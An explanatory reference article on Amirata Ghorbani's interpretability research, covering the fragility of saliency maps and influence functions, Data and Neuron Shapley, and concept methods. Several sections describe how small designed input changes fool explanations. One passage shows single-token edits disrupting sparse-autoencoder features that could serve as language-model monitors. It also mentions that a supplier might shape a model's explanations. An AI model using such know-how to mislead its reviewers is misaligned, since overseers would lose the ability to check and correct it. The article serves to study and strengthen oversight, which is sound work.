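# What Amirata Ghorbani's research implies for trusting explanations of AI models

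## What did Ghorbani study, and what does oversight need from an explanation?

Amirata Ghorbani is a machine-learning researcher who completed a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford University in 2021, supervised by James Zou. The doctorate dealt with the difficulty of explaining why neural networks, the programs behind most modern image recognition, produce the outputs they do. A neural network learns through a training procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so there is nowhere to look up why the network labels one photograph a police van and the next an ambulance. Researchers have tried to answer such questions with post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

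People can use such explanations for oversight, which means checking what a model does and why, so that they can correct it, restrict it or refuse to deploy it. A misleading explanation can be worse than none because it gives a reviewer unwarranted confidence in the model. Ghorbani and several co-authors exposed weaknesses in existing explanations and built new ones. They worked mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, so their findings may not hold for language models.

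### The thesis and its four main papers

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, asked whether a barely perceptible change to an image could leave the predicted label the same but produce a very different explanation. The AAAI conference published the paper in 2019. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, asked how to divide a model's performance fairly among its training examples, and named their answer Data Shapley. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, which Ghorbani worked on as an intern at Google Brain, asked whether an algorithm could find the visual concepts that matter to a classifier without people labelling them first. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, asked which of a network's internal units are responsible for a given success or failure.

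Ghorbani's thesis, *Model interpretation and data valuation for machine learning* (2021), joins these strands. Ghorbani begins with the point that people need to be able to interpret a model's decisions if they want to trust it and fix it when it malfunctions. If a model performs poorly for one gender or race, for example, someone has to find out why and correct it. The thesis also covers data valuation, which measures how much each piece of training data contributes to performance. Part of the motive was to work out what people should receive for their data, but Ghorbani also connects data valuation to interpretation, making the strong claim that nobody can interpret a model's behaviour without going back to the data that trained it.

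In the concept paper, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The finding was puzzling until they looked at 50 basketball photographs from the training set and found jerseys in 48 of them. Park's MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data* (2024), similarly argues that debugging a model requires relating its outputs to its training data.

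Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. In other work, Ghorbani and Zou recommend removing harmful neurons partly because a user can do it without the training data. So a person can find a fault, and sometimes repair it, with the model alone. The training data are essential for the narrower question of how the fault got there.

Even for that question, the data are only part of the answer. In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) discuss a program for sharpening blurred faces that turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Some critics blamed an unrepresentative training set. Others replied that no dataset is perfectly balanced and that a different learning objective would have done far better. Yona and colleagues point out that Data Shapley cannot settle such a dispute, because it attributes all of a model's performance to the data points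 and none to the learning algorithm. They divided responsibility between the data and the algorithm for a gender classifier that worked better for some demographic groups than for others. The algorithm's design accounted for most of the disparity, and the biased data for much less. This is one experiment with one classifier, but it shows that searching only the training data can miss the main cause.

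The papers discuss trust, repair and accountability, but Ghorbani's public remarks on trust add little to the thesis. The slides of an undated talk, Ghorbani's *Equitable Valuation of Data*, are mostly about pricing and cleaning data and briefly mention removing unfair filters from a network. Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), a news article about the same research, quotes only Zou. Neither the talk nor the article discusses AI risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, so neither shows a position on those subjects.

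### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a police van on an asphalt road. A reviewer who asks why can get four kinds of answer: the pixels that mattered, the training photographs that did, the neurons, or the recognisable things in the picture, such as the wheels or the police logo.

The first three correspond to the division Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) draw between input features, training data and internal components in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that separate research communities developed the three using much the same techniques: changing something and watching the output, computing gradients, or fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one. Concepts are a different unit of explanation, which people can recognise more easily than a pixel or a neuron.

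**Input features.** The network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The gradient of the police-van score has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the score would change if that value rose very slightly while all the others stayed the same. For example, suppose a toy model has two pixels, *a* and *b*, and its score is 2*a* + *b*². The rate for *a* is always 2, and the rate for *b* is 2*b*, so at *b* = 3 the gradient is (2, 6).

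A saliency map is a score for each input feature, saying how much it matters to one prediction. The simplest version, as Ghorbani and colleagues set it out in the fragility paper, takes the size of each gradient entry, ignores its sign, and divides by the total:

importance of pixel *j* = |∂S/∂x_j| ÷ Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|

Here S is the score of the predicted class and x_j is the value of pixel *j*. In the toy model the two pixels get 0.25 and 0.75. If *b* falls to 0.5, the gradient becomes (2, 1) and *a* is now the more important pixel. A gradient map therefore describes the network at one particular image and may not describe it at others. Gradient maps are attractive because they need only one or a few passes through the network. Another method, covering parts of the picture with grey squares and recording how the prediction changes, needs a fresh run for every part.

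**Training examples.** The obvious way to find out whether a particular training photograph mattered is to delete it, train the network again and compare the results. With thousands of photographs this is hopelessly slow. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. Statisticians devised the method for linear regression, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to modern networks in 2017. For a training example z_i and a test example z_t the formula is

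I(z_i, z_t) = −∇L(z_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

L is the loss, a number that is large when the network's prediction is bad. The gradients are taken with respect to the network's parameters, not pixels. The rightmost term, ∇L(z_i), describes how the training photograph pulls on the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and its inverse converts that pull into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. The remaining term converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test photograph. A negative result means that giving the training photograph more weight would make the network do better on the police van. The derivation assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, but Zhang and colleagues note that neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption.

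Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a single prediction. Data Shapley scores each example by its contribution to a performance metric, such as accuracy on a whole test set, so the two methods can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong.

A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the numbers it receives. In image networks, a filter is a group of neurons that apply the same pattern detector across the whole picture. To measure what a filter contributes, Ghorbani and Zou fix its output at its average over a set of images, which blocks the information passing through it but keeps the signal at its typical level. They then check how performance changes, for example how many police vans the network still recognises. Switching neurons off one at a time can mislead because neurons interact, and two might help only when both are present.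 Ghorbani and Zou therefore use the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over all the orders in which the group could be assembled.

A reviewer may care less about individual pixels than about whether a concept, such as a police logo, affects a network's score for police vans. TCAV, which Been Kim and co-workers published in 2018, measures this. The reviewer collects some pictures of police logos (10 to 20 can be enough) and some random pictures. The network turns each picture into a pattern of internal activity, and a simple classifier finds the direction in which the logo patterns differ from the random ones. The reviewer then uses many photographs of police vans to test whether the police-van score would rise if each photograph's internal pattern moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which it would, so 45 out of 50 gives a score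 of 0.9. Because this measures how often the concept helps and not by how much, a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as high as a decisive one.

TCAV can only measure concepts that somebody has supplied. Ghorbani and colleagues' automatic method removes that requirement for images by grouping similar image fragments. A sparse autoencoder removes it by learning a large set of features from a model's internal activity. It is a second network, one half of which converts the activity into a long list of feature strengths, while the other half approximately rebuilds the activity from that list. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so most strengths are at or near zero for any given input. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what it stands for. Their interpretation may be wrong even when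 the reconstruction is good.

### Four tests for oversight

The four tests below are this reference's own criteria for whether a reviewer can act on an explanation. Ghorbani did not propose them as a set, although the papers give reasons for each.

**Stability.** An explanation should not change substantially when nothing relevant has changed. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a tissue image malignant and a saliency map that highlights one region, which a doctor might then biopsy. If a visually indistinguishable image gets the same label but the map highlights a different region, the doctor has no good reason to trust either map. This is also a security problem, because someone who can alter the image slightly could redirect the doctor's attention without changing the diagnosis.

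**Faithfulness** requires the explanation to correctly report what the model's output depends on. Stability does not guarantee this. A method that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable but give the reviewer no information. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier research in which some saliency methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one whose predictions were random. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw identical explanations confidently drew contradictory conclusions from them, so a reviewer cannot judge faithfulness by eye.

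An explanation can also be faithful but unstable. In the fragility paper, Ghorbani and colleagues maintain that a saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after their perturbation, and that the perturbation changes the sensitivity itself. This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives limited comfort to a reviewer who approves a model based on one map, because the reviewer also wants to know how the model will behave on the next photograph.

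Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. When a network already gives "police van" a score near the maximum, brightening the logo slightly may hardly raise that score, so the gradient there is close to zero. Painting over the logo might still change the label. The gradient map would be accurate about small changes but would badly mislead a reviewer who read it as showing the logo's overall importance.

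**Actionability.** The explanation should point to something that people can change. Ghorbani and Zou compare a failing model to a broken-down car, where it is critical to know which component caused the trouble. Scores for neurons and training examples meet this need in principle, since an engineer can switch off a neuron or correct a wrong label. A saliency map identifies part of one photograph, which may justify distrusting that prediction but does not by itself show how to repair the network. The sharpened-face dispute illustrates how an explanation can point to something changeable and still be incomplete. A team could spend months rebalancing its data when the algorithm caused most of the problem.

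An explanation should be able to reveal a problem that nobody has thought to look for. Methods like TCAV are weakest here because, as Ghorbani and colleagues observe, there are unlimited possible concepts and people may fail to choose the right ones. For example, a reviewer can test whether the network recognises police vans by the asphalt beneath them, but only if that possibility has occurred to the reviewer. Methods that rank every training example or every neuron do not require anyone to guess a concept, but someone must still choose a performance metric. Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of a data point depends on this metric, as well as on the learning algorithm and the rest of the training data. If the metric does not register poor performance on some group of people, the ranking will not reveal the problem.

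## Can an explanation be trusted if a tiny change to the input alters it?

In the fragility paper, Ghorbani and colleagues turned the worry about the doctor and the biopsy into an optimisation problem. Take a trained network with fixed parameters, an image x, and an explanation I(x), which is a list of scores for pixels or for training examples. Then look for the small change δ that alters the explanation most:

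maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to |δ_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value *j*, and the same predicted label for x and x + δ

D measures how different the two explanations are, and ε limits how much each pixel value may change. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value can change by about 3% of the scale, which people can barely see. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so δ may change every pixel at once.

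### The experiments on images

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A small network called SqueezeNet had classified all of them correctly. They explained each prediction with three saliency methods: the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at 100 steps between a reference picture and the real one, which helps when the gradient at the real picture is close to zero. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference picture and passes the differences back to the pixels.

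As a baseline, Ghorbani's team moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random. For all three methods, the maps before and after shared, on average, fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. Changes designed to alter the maps had a much larger effect, without changing the predicted labels. The maps from integrated gradients changed least. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the designed change, but the focus of all three maps moved to a cloud above the truck.

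The 30% figure for random noise overstates the change a reviewer would see, even though that result looks the most alarming because it needs no attacker. The paper's appendix reports that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small patches were sensitive. Both findings can hold because the top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224 by 224 picture, a common size. Noise can replace many of them with their neighbours while the same region stays bright. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the distance the map's centre of mass moved matched people's impression of change better than the rank measures did. The designed changes are stronger evidence because they moved the bright region itself.

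Ghorbani and colleagues also tested influence functions. They trained the last layer of a larger network on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on held-out photographs. For each of 200 test flowers, they ranked the training photographs by their influence on the prediction, then altered the test image by a change of size 8 designed to weaken the influence of the top three. On average, only 2 of the 5 most influential photographs stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about size 10 had a much milder effect, lowering the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, to 0.8.

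In one case, the network became more confident that a photograph showed a sunflower, but the training photographs with the most influence on that prediction changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. A reviewer who asked which data lay behind the prediction would have been baffled by the answer. The experiment covers only influence through the last layer, and whether influence estimates are accurate in large networks is a separate question.

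### Why a small change can matter so much

A gradient map describes how steeply the score rises with each pixel. If the steepness itself changes quickly, so does the map. For a small change δ,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

H is again a Hessian, but this one describes how the class score curves as the pixels change. If the score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, H is zero and the gradient is the same for every image.

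Two features are enough to show the effect of curvature. Let S = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, whose gradient is (x₁, x₂). At (0.51, 0.49), the score is 0.2501 and feature 1 ranks first. Changing each feature by 0.02, to (0.49, 0.51), leaves the score unchanged but puts feature 2 first. The example also shows how a rank measure can exaggerate a modest change, since the ranking reverses completely while the importance scores only go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%.

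To show why images are especially vulnerable, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a model with a single unit, S = g(w·x). Here w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and g is a curved function. The gradient is g′(w·x)w, and a small change δ alters each of its entries by the relative amount

(w·δ) g″(w·x) ÷ g′(w·x)

If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, which can grow with the number of inputs even when the weights' overall length stays fixed. For example, if *d* equal weights have squares that add up to 1, each weight is 1/√d and the L1 norm is √d, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. Many changes too small to see therefore add up to a large effect. Consistent with this, the explanations of small CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to disturb than those of ImageNet photographs, although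 the networks also differed.

The one-unit model explains less than it seems to, though. Changing the input scales every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so if one doubles, they all double. The saliency map divides each entry by the total, so the factor cancels and the map doesn't change. Ghorbani and his coauthors also note that, in this model, the input change that disturbs the gradient most also disturbs the prediction.

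A change of ranking needs a richer model, such as one with two units:

S = v₁g(w₁·x) + v₂g(w₂·x)

The network's gradient is v₁g′(w₁·x)w₁ + v₂g′(w₂·x)w₂, a mixture of two sets of weights. A small change in the input can make one unit's slope steeper and the other's shallower, which alters the mixture. The two-feature example is a network of this kind, with g(u) = u²/2 and one input per unit. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues show for a simple two-layer network that the input direction that most changes the map is generally different from the one that most changes the score, which is why an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same.

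In many image networks, the curvature is concentrated in sharp bends because the networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that such a network's score is made of linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the border. Two images on either side of a border can have almost the same score but very different maps.

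### Is the method or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the map is correct at both images and that the network is the source of the instability. The two-feature example supports this, because the score responds more to feature 1 at the first point and more to feature 2 at the second. Under this defense, though, the map is faithful only for very small changes to one image, so it is a poor guide to nearby cases. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that a gradient-based explanation is completely faithful only when the model has no curvature.

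The reply also doesn't cover every method. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) compared several on the same classifier of handwritten digits. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, was particularly unstable. If methods differ in stability on the same network, the network can't be the only cause of the instability.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, objected to the original experiment. Ghorbani and colleagues had kept the label fixed, but a network's output can change considerably while its label stays the same, and a new explanation may then correctly describe new behaviour. Ghorbani and colleagues report no significant change in confidence, but Dombrowski and colleagues say that such attacks often changed the output significantly.

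Dombrowski and colleagues therefore required the whole output, covering every class, to stay approximately constant. They also tried something harder, making the new map match one chosen in advance. They tested six explanation methods on 100 randomly chosen images each and succeeded with all six. For example, they made the explanation for a picture of a dog match the one for a picture of a cat. The output typically changed by around 0.001, and three other network designs gave comparable results. So an explanation can change drastically even when the prediction and its confidence hardly change.

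Their account of the cause is geometric. All the images that receive exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. On a flat surface the perpendicular points the same way everywhere, but on a sharply curved one it can swing round within a short distance. For two images p and p₀ on the surface, they prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

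Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby, and d is the distance between the images along the surface. In the two-feature example, the surface is a circle of radius 0.707, so its curvature is 1.41. The two points are 0.028 apart along the circle, so the bound is 0.04, and the scaled gradient changes by 0.04.

The theorem applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU. β sets how sharply softplus bends, and C depends on the network's weights. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the right-hand bound becomes useless. The distance also matters, because two nearly identical images can be far apart when measured along a crumpled surface.

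Dombrowski and colleagues agree that the network's curvature is an important cause, but their remedy changes the explanation method. They make a copy of the network, replace each ReLU in it with a softplus whose β is around 1, and compute the map from that copy. The original network still makes the predictions. Smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images and made manipulation considerably harder for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but took more computation.

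### What smoothing costs

A NeurIPS referee reviewing *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) asked whether a map computed from a smoothed version of the network still explains the original one. Dombrowski and colleagues have a partial answer. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, the original network's accuracy fell faster with the smoothed map's ranking than with the plain gradient's, which suggests that the smoothed map found pixels that mattered more.

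Some smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful, but too much makes it less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad on handwritten digits with increasingly wide smoothing. The explanations became steadily more stable, while their measured faithfulness first improved and then worsened. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad involves a trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

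Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe how smoothing can hide what a network relies on. ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their gradient maps grainy. Smoothing removes the grain from the map, but the network still uses those pixels. This makes the map less useful for oversight, because a reviewer would want to know that a model depends on a few stray pixels.

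Changing the network itself avoids this problem. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with rounded units from the start and got simpler gradient maps without a separate copy. Tan and Tian prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so making the model robust also makes its explanations robust. Ghorbani and colleagues had already proposed limiting a network's nonlinearity during training, though they called their supporting calculation suggestive, not conclusive. But the reviewer must be able to retrain the model or persuade its developer to.

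Complete stability would be the wrong goal, because an explanation should change when a tiny change to the input switches the model's output from "benign" to "malignant". *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that no locally faithful explanation can be stable where a model's output jumps.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* argues that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a particular failure may want to trace the output back to the input exactly, including any reliance on noise, and an unsmoothed map can serve that purpose. Someone trying to understand what a model generally does needs to know which aspects it uses consistently across similar inputs, so they should compare maps across many similar images.

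All of this assumes that the model was not built to produce misleading explanations, but Dombrowski and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a model's supplier may be able to shape its explanations.

### Concepts and language models

Small changes can also distort explanations built from recognisable concepts, even though these don't depend on the exact score of each pixel, as pixel maps do. Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed this for TCAV in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They left the network and the images being explained alone, and slightly altered the example pictures that define a concept such as stripes. A person would still see stripes in the pictures, but the network's internal patterns for them had changed, so TCAV measured the wrong direction.

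Their main example was how important stripes are to the class "zebra". They used a version of the TCAV score that averages the size of the effect instead of counting how many images show it. The table gives the scores at four layers of one network, with the designed change aimed at the layer being measured.

| Layer | Original examples | Random noise added | Designed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
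| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The designed changes cut the score by roughly 40% to 60%. They could also make an irrelevant concept appear important, such as corgis for the class "honeycomb". A team may reuse one set of concept pictures for many reviews, so a single corrupted set could distort all of them. Brown and Kvinge also conclude that TCAV is brittle under ordinary noise, but the evidence for this is weaker, since noise had a large effect at only one of the four layers.

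For language models, the closest counterpart to the fragility experiments comes from Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied sparse autoencoders for the open models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. They replaced or added a single token (a word or part of a word) and compared the most active features before and after.

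One well-chosen token was enough to reduce the overlap with the original features to roughly 20–30%, or to nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. Attempts to manipulate particular features succeeded for over 60% of those selected, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. Attempts to switch on the least active features failed, probably because many of those never activate for any input.

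Changing a word can change the meaning of a text, so some change in the features may be correct. Li and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to check whether the language model's own activity still carried the main concept, such as whether a request was harmful. After the token changes, the classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and in several cases no more often. This suggests that the sparse autoencoder was the main source of the fragility, whereas much of the fragility of gradient maps came from the network. The evidence is limited because each classifier tracked only one broad concept and could have missed finer changes in the model's activity.

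Li and colleagues also tried harmless edits that replaced one word with a synonym. About 30% of the most active features changed, but none of the individual features they were tracking switched on or off. A monitor based on one strongly active feature may therefore still work after ordinary rewording, even though a full list of active features would look quite different.

Rare features are less dependable than common ones. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They studied a common design that keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input. In GPT-2, a small, old language model, common features stayed active 95.6% of the time and rare ones 58.5%.

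The cutoff was the cause, because many rare features only just made the top *k* and a slight change in wording let other features displace them. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 reduced the rare features' average survival rate from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity more accurately. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee stable features. This matters for oversight because the behaviour a reviewer most wants to catch may also be rare.

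The problem varies widely between models. In a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features survived paraphrasing 92.9% of the time. Huang and colleagues also devised a training method that keeps active features above their competitors. It raised survival in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% on a fresh set of texts, but it did not help in Gemma-2-9B. Some of the lost features may have tracked particular words, in which case they should switch off when a paraphrase removes those words.

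*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) made the input more specific instead of rewording it. The study added up to five compatible adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and looked at the features active on the noun. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features typically switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing, so a reviewer who inspects only one layer can't treat a missing feature as proof that the model never registered the concept.

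The features a sparse autoencoder finds can depend on the training run, even when the input does not change. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that different runs are likely to produce different sets of features. Two reviewers could therefore train sparse autoencoders on the same language model and describe it using different features. The paper's modified design improves stability, but until such designs are standard, a reviewer would do well to check that an important feature appears in more than one run.

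## Do Shapley scores show which data and which neurons are responsible?

Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley scores divide a model's overall performance among its training examples or its filters, whereas saliency maps and influence functions explain single predictions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

### How the formula divides credit

Suppose there are *n* contributors, and V(S) is the performance metric when only the contributors in the set S take part. For data, this means training a model on S alone and measuring, say, its accuracy. For neurons, it means switching off the filters outside S, without retraining. The Shapley value of contributor *i* is

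φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] ÷ C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that excludes *i*, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The result is the average change in the metric from adding *i*, taken over all possible orders of adding the elements.

For example, suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.5 with no training data and 0.8 after training on either or both of two identical examples. The simplest way to assign credit, leave-one-out, measures how far accuracy falls when one example is removed from the full set. It gives each example 0 because accuracy stays at 0.8 with the other, even though together they account for the whole gain of 0.3. In the Shapley calculation, whichever example is added first raises accuracy by 0.3, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.15.

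Adding a third copy cuts each copy's share to 0.10, even though the first example hasn't changed. Splitting credit this way may be reasonable for dividing money, but it can mislead someone reviewing the data. If a hundred copies of one harmful text damage a model, each copy gets a hundredth of the blame and may look harmless.

Scoring whole groups of examples helps. Ghorbani and Zou scored patient data from 22 British health centres, treating each centre as a group, and found that Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the best predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly. They suggest this difference from the wider population explains the negative score.

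Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three conditions:

- A contributor that never changes the metric, whatever set it joins, gets zero.
- Two contributors that always make the same difference get equal scores.
- If the metric is the sum of two others, such as performance on two test images, each contributor's score is the sum of its scores on those two.

They present the Shapley value as the only rule, up to a constant, that meets these conditions, but leave-one-out meets them too. The Shapley value is unique only if the shares must also add up to the whole, a fourth condition that *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) lists. In the example, the Shapley shares add up to 0.3 and the leave-one-out shares to 0.

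Calculating Shapley scores exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, and the number of subsets of 3,000 examples has more than 900 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the scores from a sample of random orders. In each order, they add the examples one by one, retrain the model each time and record the change in performance. Once performance is close to its full-data level, they record zero for the remaining examples and start another order. Each example's score is its average across the orders. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, which are small enough for exact calculation, the correlation between estimated and true scores was at least 0.98.

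"Neuron Shapley" scores neurons by starting from the complete network and removing filters in random order. To limit the computation, it concentrates on filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. Even so, scoring the filters of one image classifier took 21 hours on 100 machines.

### Finding wrong labels and harmful filters

In one test of Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou flipped the labels of 600 of the 3,000 messages used to train a spam filter. They then inspected the messages, starting with the lowest score, and the mislabelled ones turned up early. The same happened with 100 wrong labels among 1,000 flower photographs and 100 among 1,000 pictures of clothing. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well on the flowers, but on the other two datasets it did about as badly as checking at random.

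A second experiment used a collection of faces in which only 21% of the people were women and 5% were Black. Ghorbani and Zou scored each photograph by how much it helped a gender classifier on a different set of faces, balanced by sex and skin colour. They dropped the photographs with negative scores, all of which showed men, then weighted the rest by their scores and retrained the classifier's last layer. Accuracy on 400 held-out faces from the balanced set rose from 84.1% to 91.5%.

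Ghorbani and Zou used Neuron Shapley to score the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference. They also scored filters by how much each one helped the network recognise a single class, such as zebras. Removing the top 40 for a class ruined recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact.

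They then tried to repair a gender classifier that classified only 54.7% of Black women correctly. They scored its filters on half of the balanced faces, removed the ones with the most negative scores and tested the edited classifier on the other half. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the balanced faces rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original kind of test photograph fell slightly.

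Both face experiments relied on a balanced set of faces, which existed because earlier researchers had already found that such classifiers did worse for women and minorities. The classifier in the repair experiment was 98.0% accurate on its original test photographs. Scores based on those photographs would probably not have singled out the harmful filters, because there were so few errors to attribute to them. Shapley scores can therefore locate the source of a fault only when researchers already know the fault exists.

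People can sometimes learn more by looking at what the top-scoring filters respond to. Among the filters that mattered most for recognising dumbbells, one responded to people with visible arms, probably because arms and dumbbells often appear together in photographs. The scores narrowed down which filters to inspect, but a person had to look at pictures to notice the arms.

### Fair shares, causes and safe repairs

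A high score can seem to show three separate things: that a filter deserves the blame for a problem, that it caused the problem, and that removing it would fix the problem. The division counts as fair because it meets the four conditions, so no experiment can confirm or refute its fairness. Anyone who rejects the conditions or the metric has no reason to accept the shares as fair.

The removal experiments support a causal claim, since Ghorbani and Zou changed the network and its behaviour changed. But they removed filters in groups, and a single filter's score is an average that can hide its effects. A NeurIPS referee of their paper pointed out that a filter with a score of zero may still have a significant role. For instance, a filter scores zero if it raises accuracy by 10 points in half of the orders and lowers it by 10 points in the other half.

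Filters that do the same job split the credit, as identical training examples do, so a low score may only mean that a filter has a backup. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier while randomly switching filters off, which encourages a network to develop backups. Removing the top filters hurt this classifier less than the first, and removing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, did little harm. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its accuracy, so a few filters remained critical.

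For data, the causal claim is about the training procedure. Data Shapley averages over many retrained models, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, it gives the same scores for every model the procedure might produce. It can't explain why one model misbehaves when another, trained on the same data with a different random start, does not.

The evidence that removing filters is a safe repair is weaker. Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3 with images slightly altered to make it give randomly chosen labels, and nearly 100% of the attacks succeeded. Removing 16 filters cut the success rate to 0.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. The change also gave some protection against attacks designed on other networks, which succeeded 37% less often. But Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed for the altered network would still work, and a real attacker would design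 one. The face repair has better support because it worked on faces that were not used in the scoring, although they came from the same collection.

Removing a neuron can also impair the model's other abilities, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are partly an attempt to avoid this problem. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the motivating hypothesis is that the autoencoders' features come closer than neurons to having a single meaning.

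### How much depends on the analyst

Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that scores depend on context, and this dependence can be large. When they scored the 22 health centres for ten cancers with three kinds of model, the rank correlations between models ranged from −0.17 to 0.80. They consider this dependence desirable because different models can need different data.

That defence doesn't cover choices that an analyst makes for no particular reason. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point to models trained on only a handful of examples, which nobody would use but whose accuracy the formula needs. Suppose training on example A alone gives an accuracy of 0.8, B alone gives 0.5, the same as no data, and both together give 0.8. A's Shapley score is then 0.3 and B's is 0. If the analyst instead treats any model trained on fewer than two examples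 as untrained, with an accuracy of 0.5, accuracy rises only when both examples are present, so each scores 0.15. The final model is the same, but B now gets half the credit despite being useless.

In a credit dataset, changing this rule alone could raise the median person's payout by about five times the average payout. Across all the datasets and choices that Diehl and Wilson tested, between 2% and 5% of examples moved into or out of the lowest-scoring 10%, the group an engineer might delete. They also show that a dishonest analyst could search for a rule that favours particular contributors with little extra effort. *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* argues that these choices threaten the fairness that made the Shapley value attractive.

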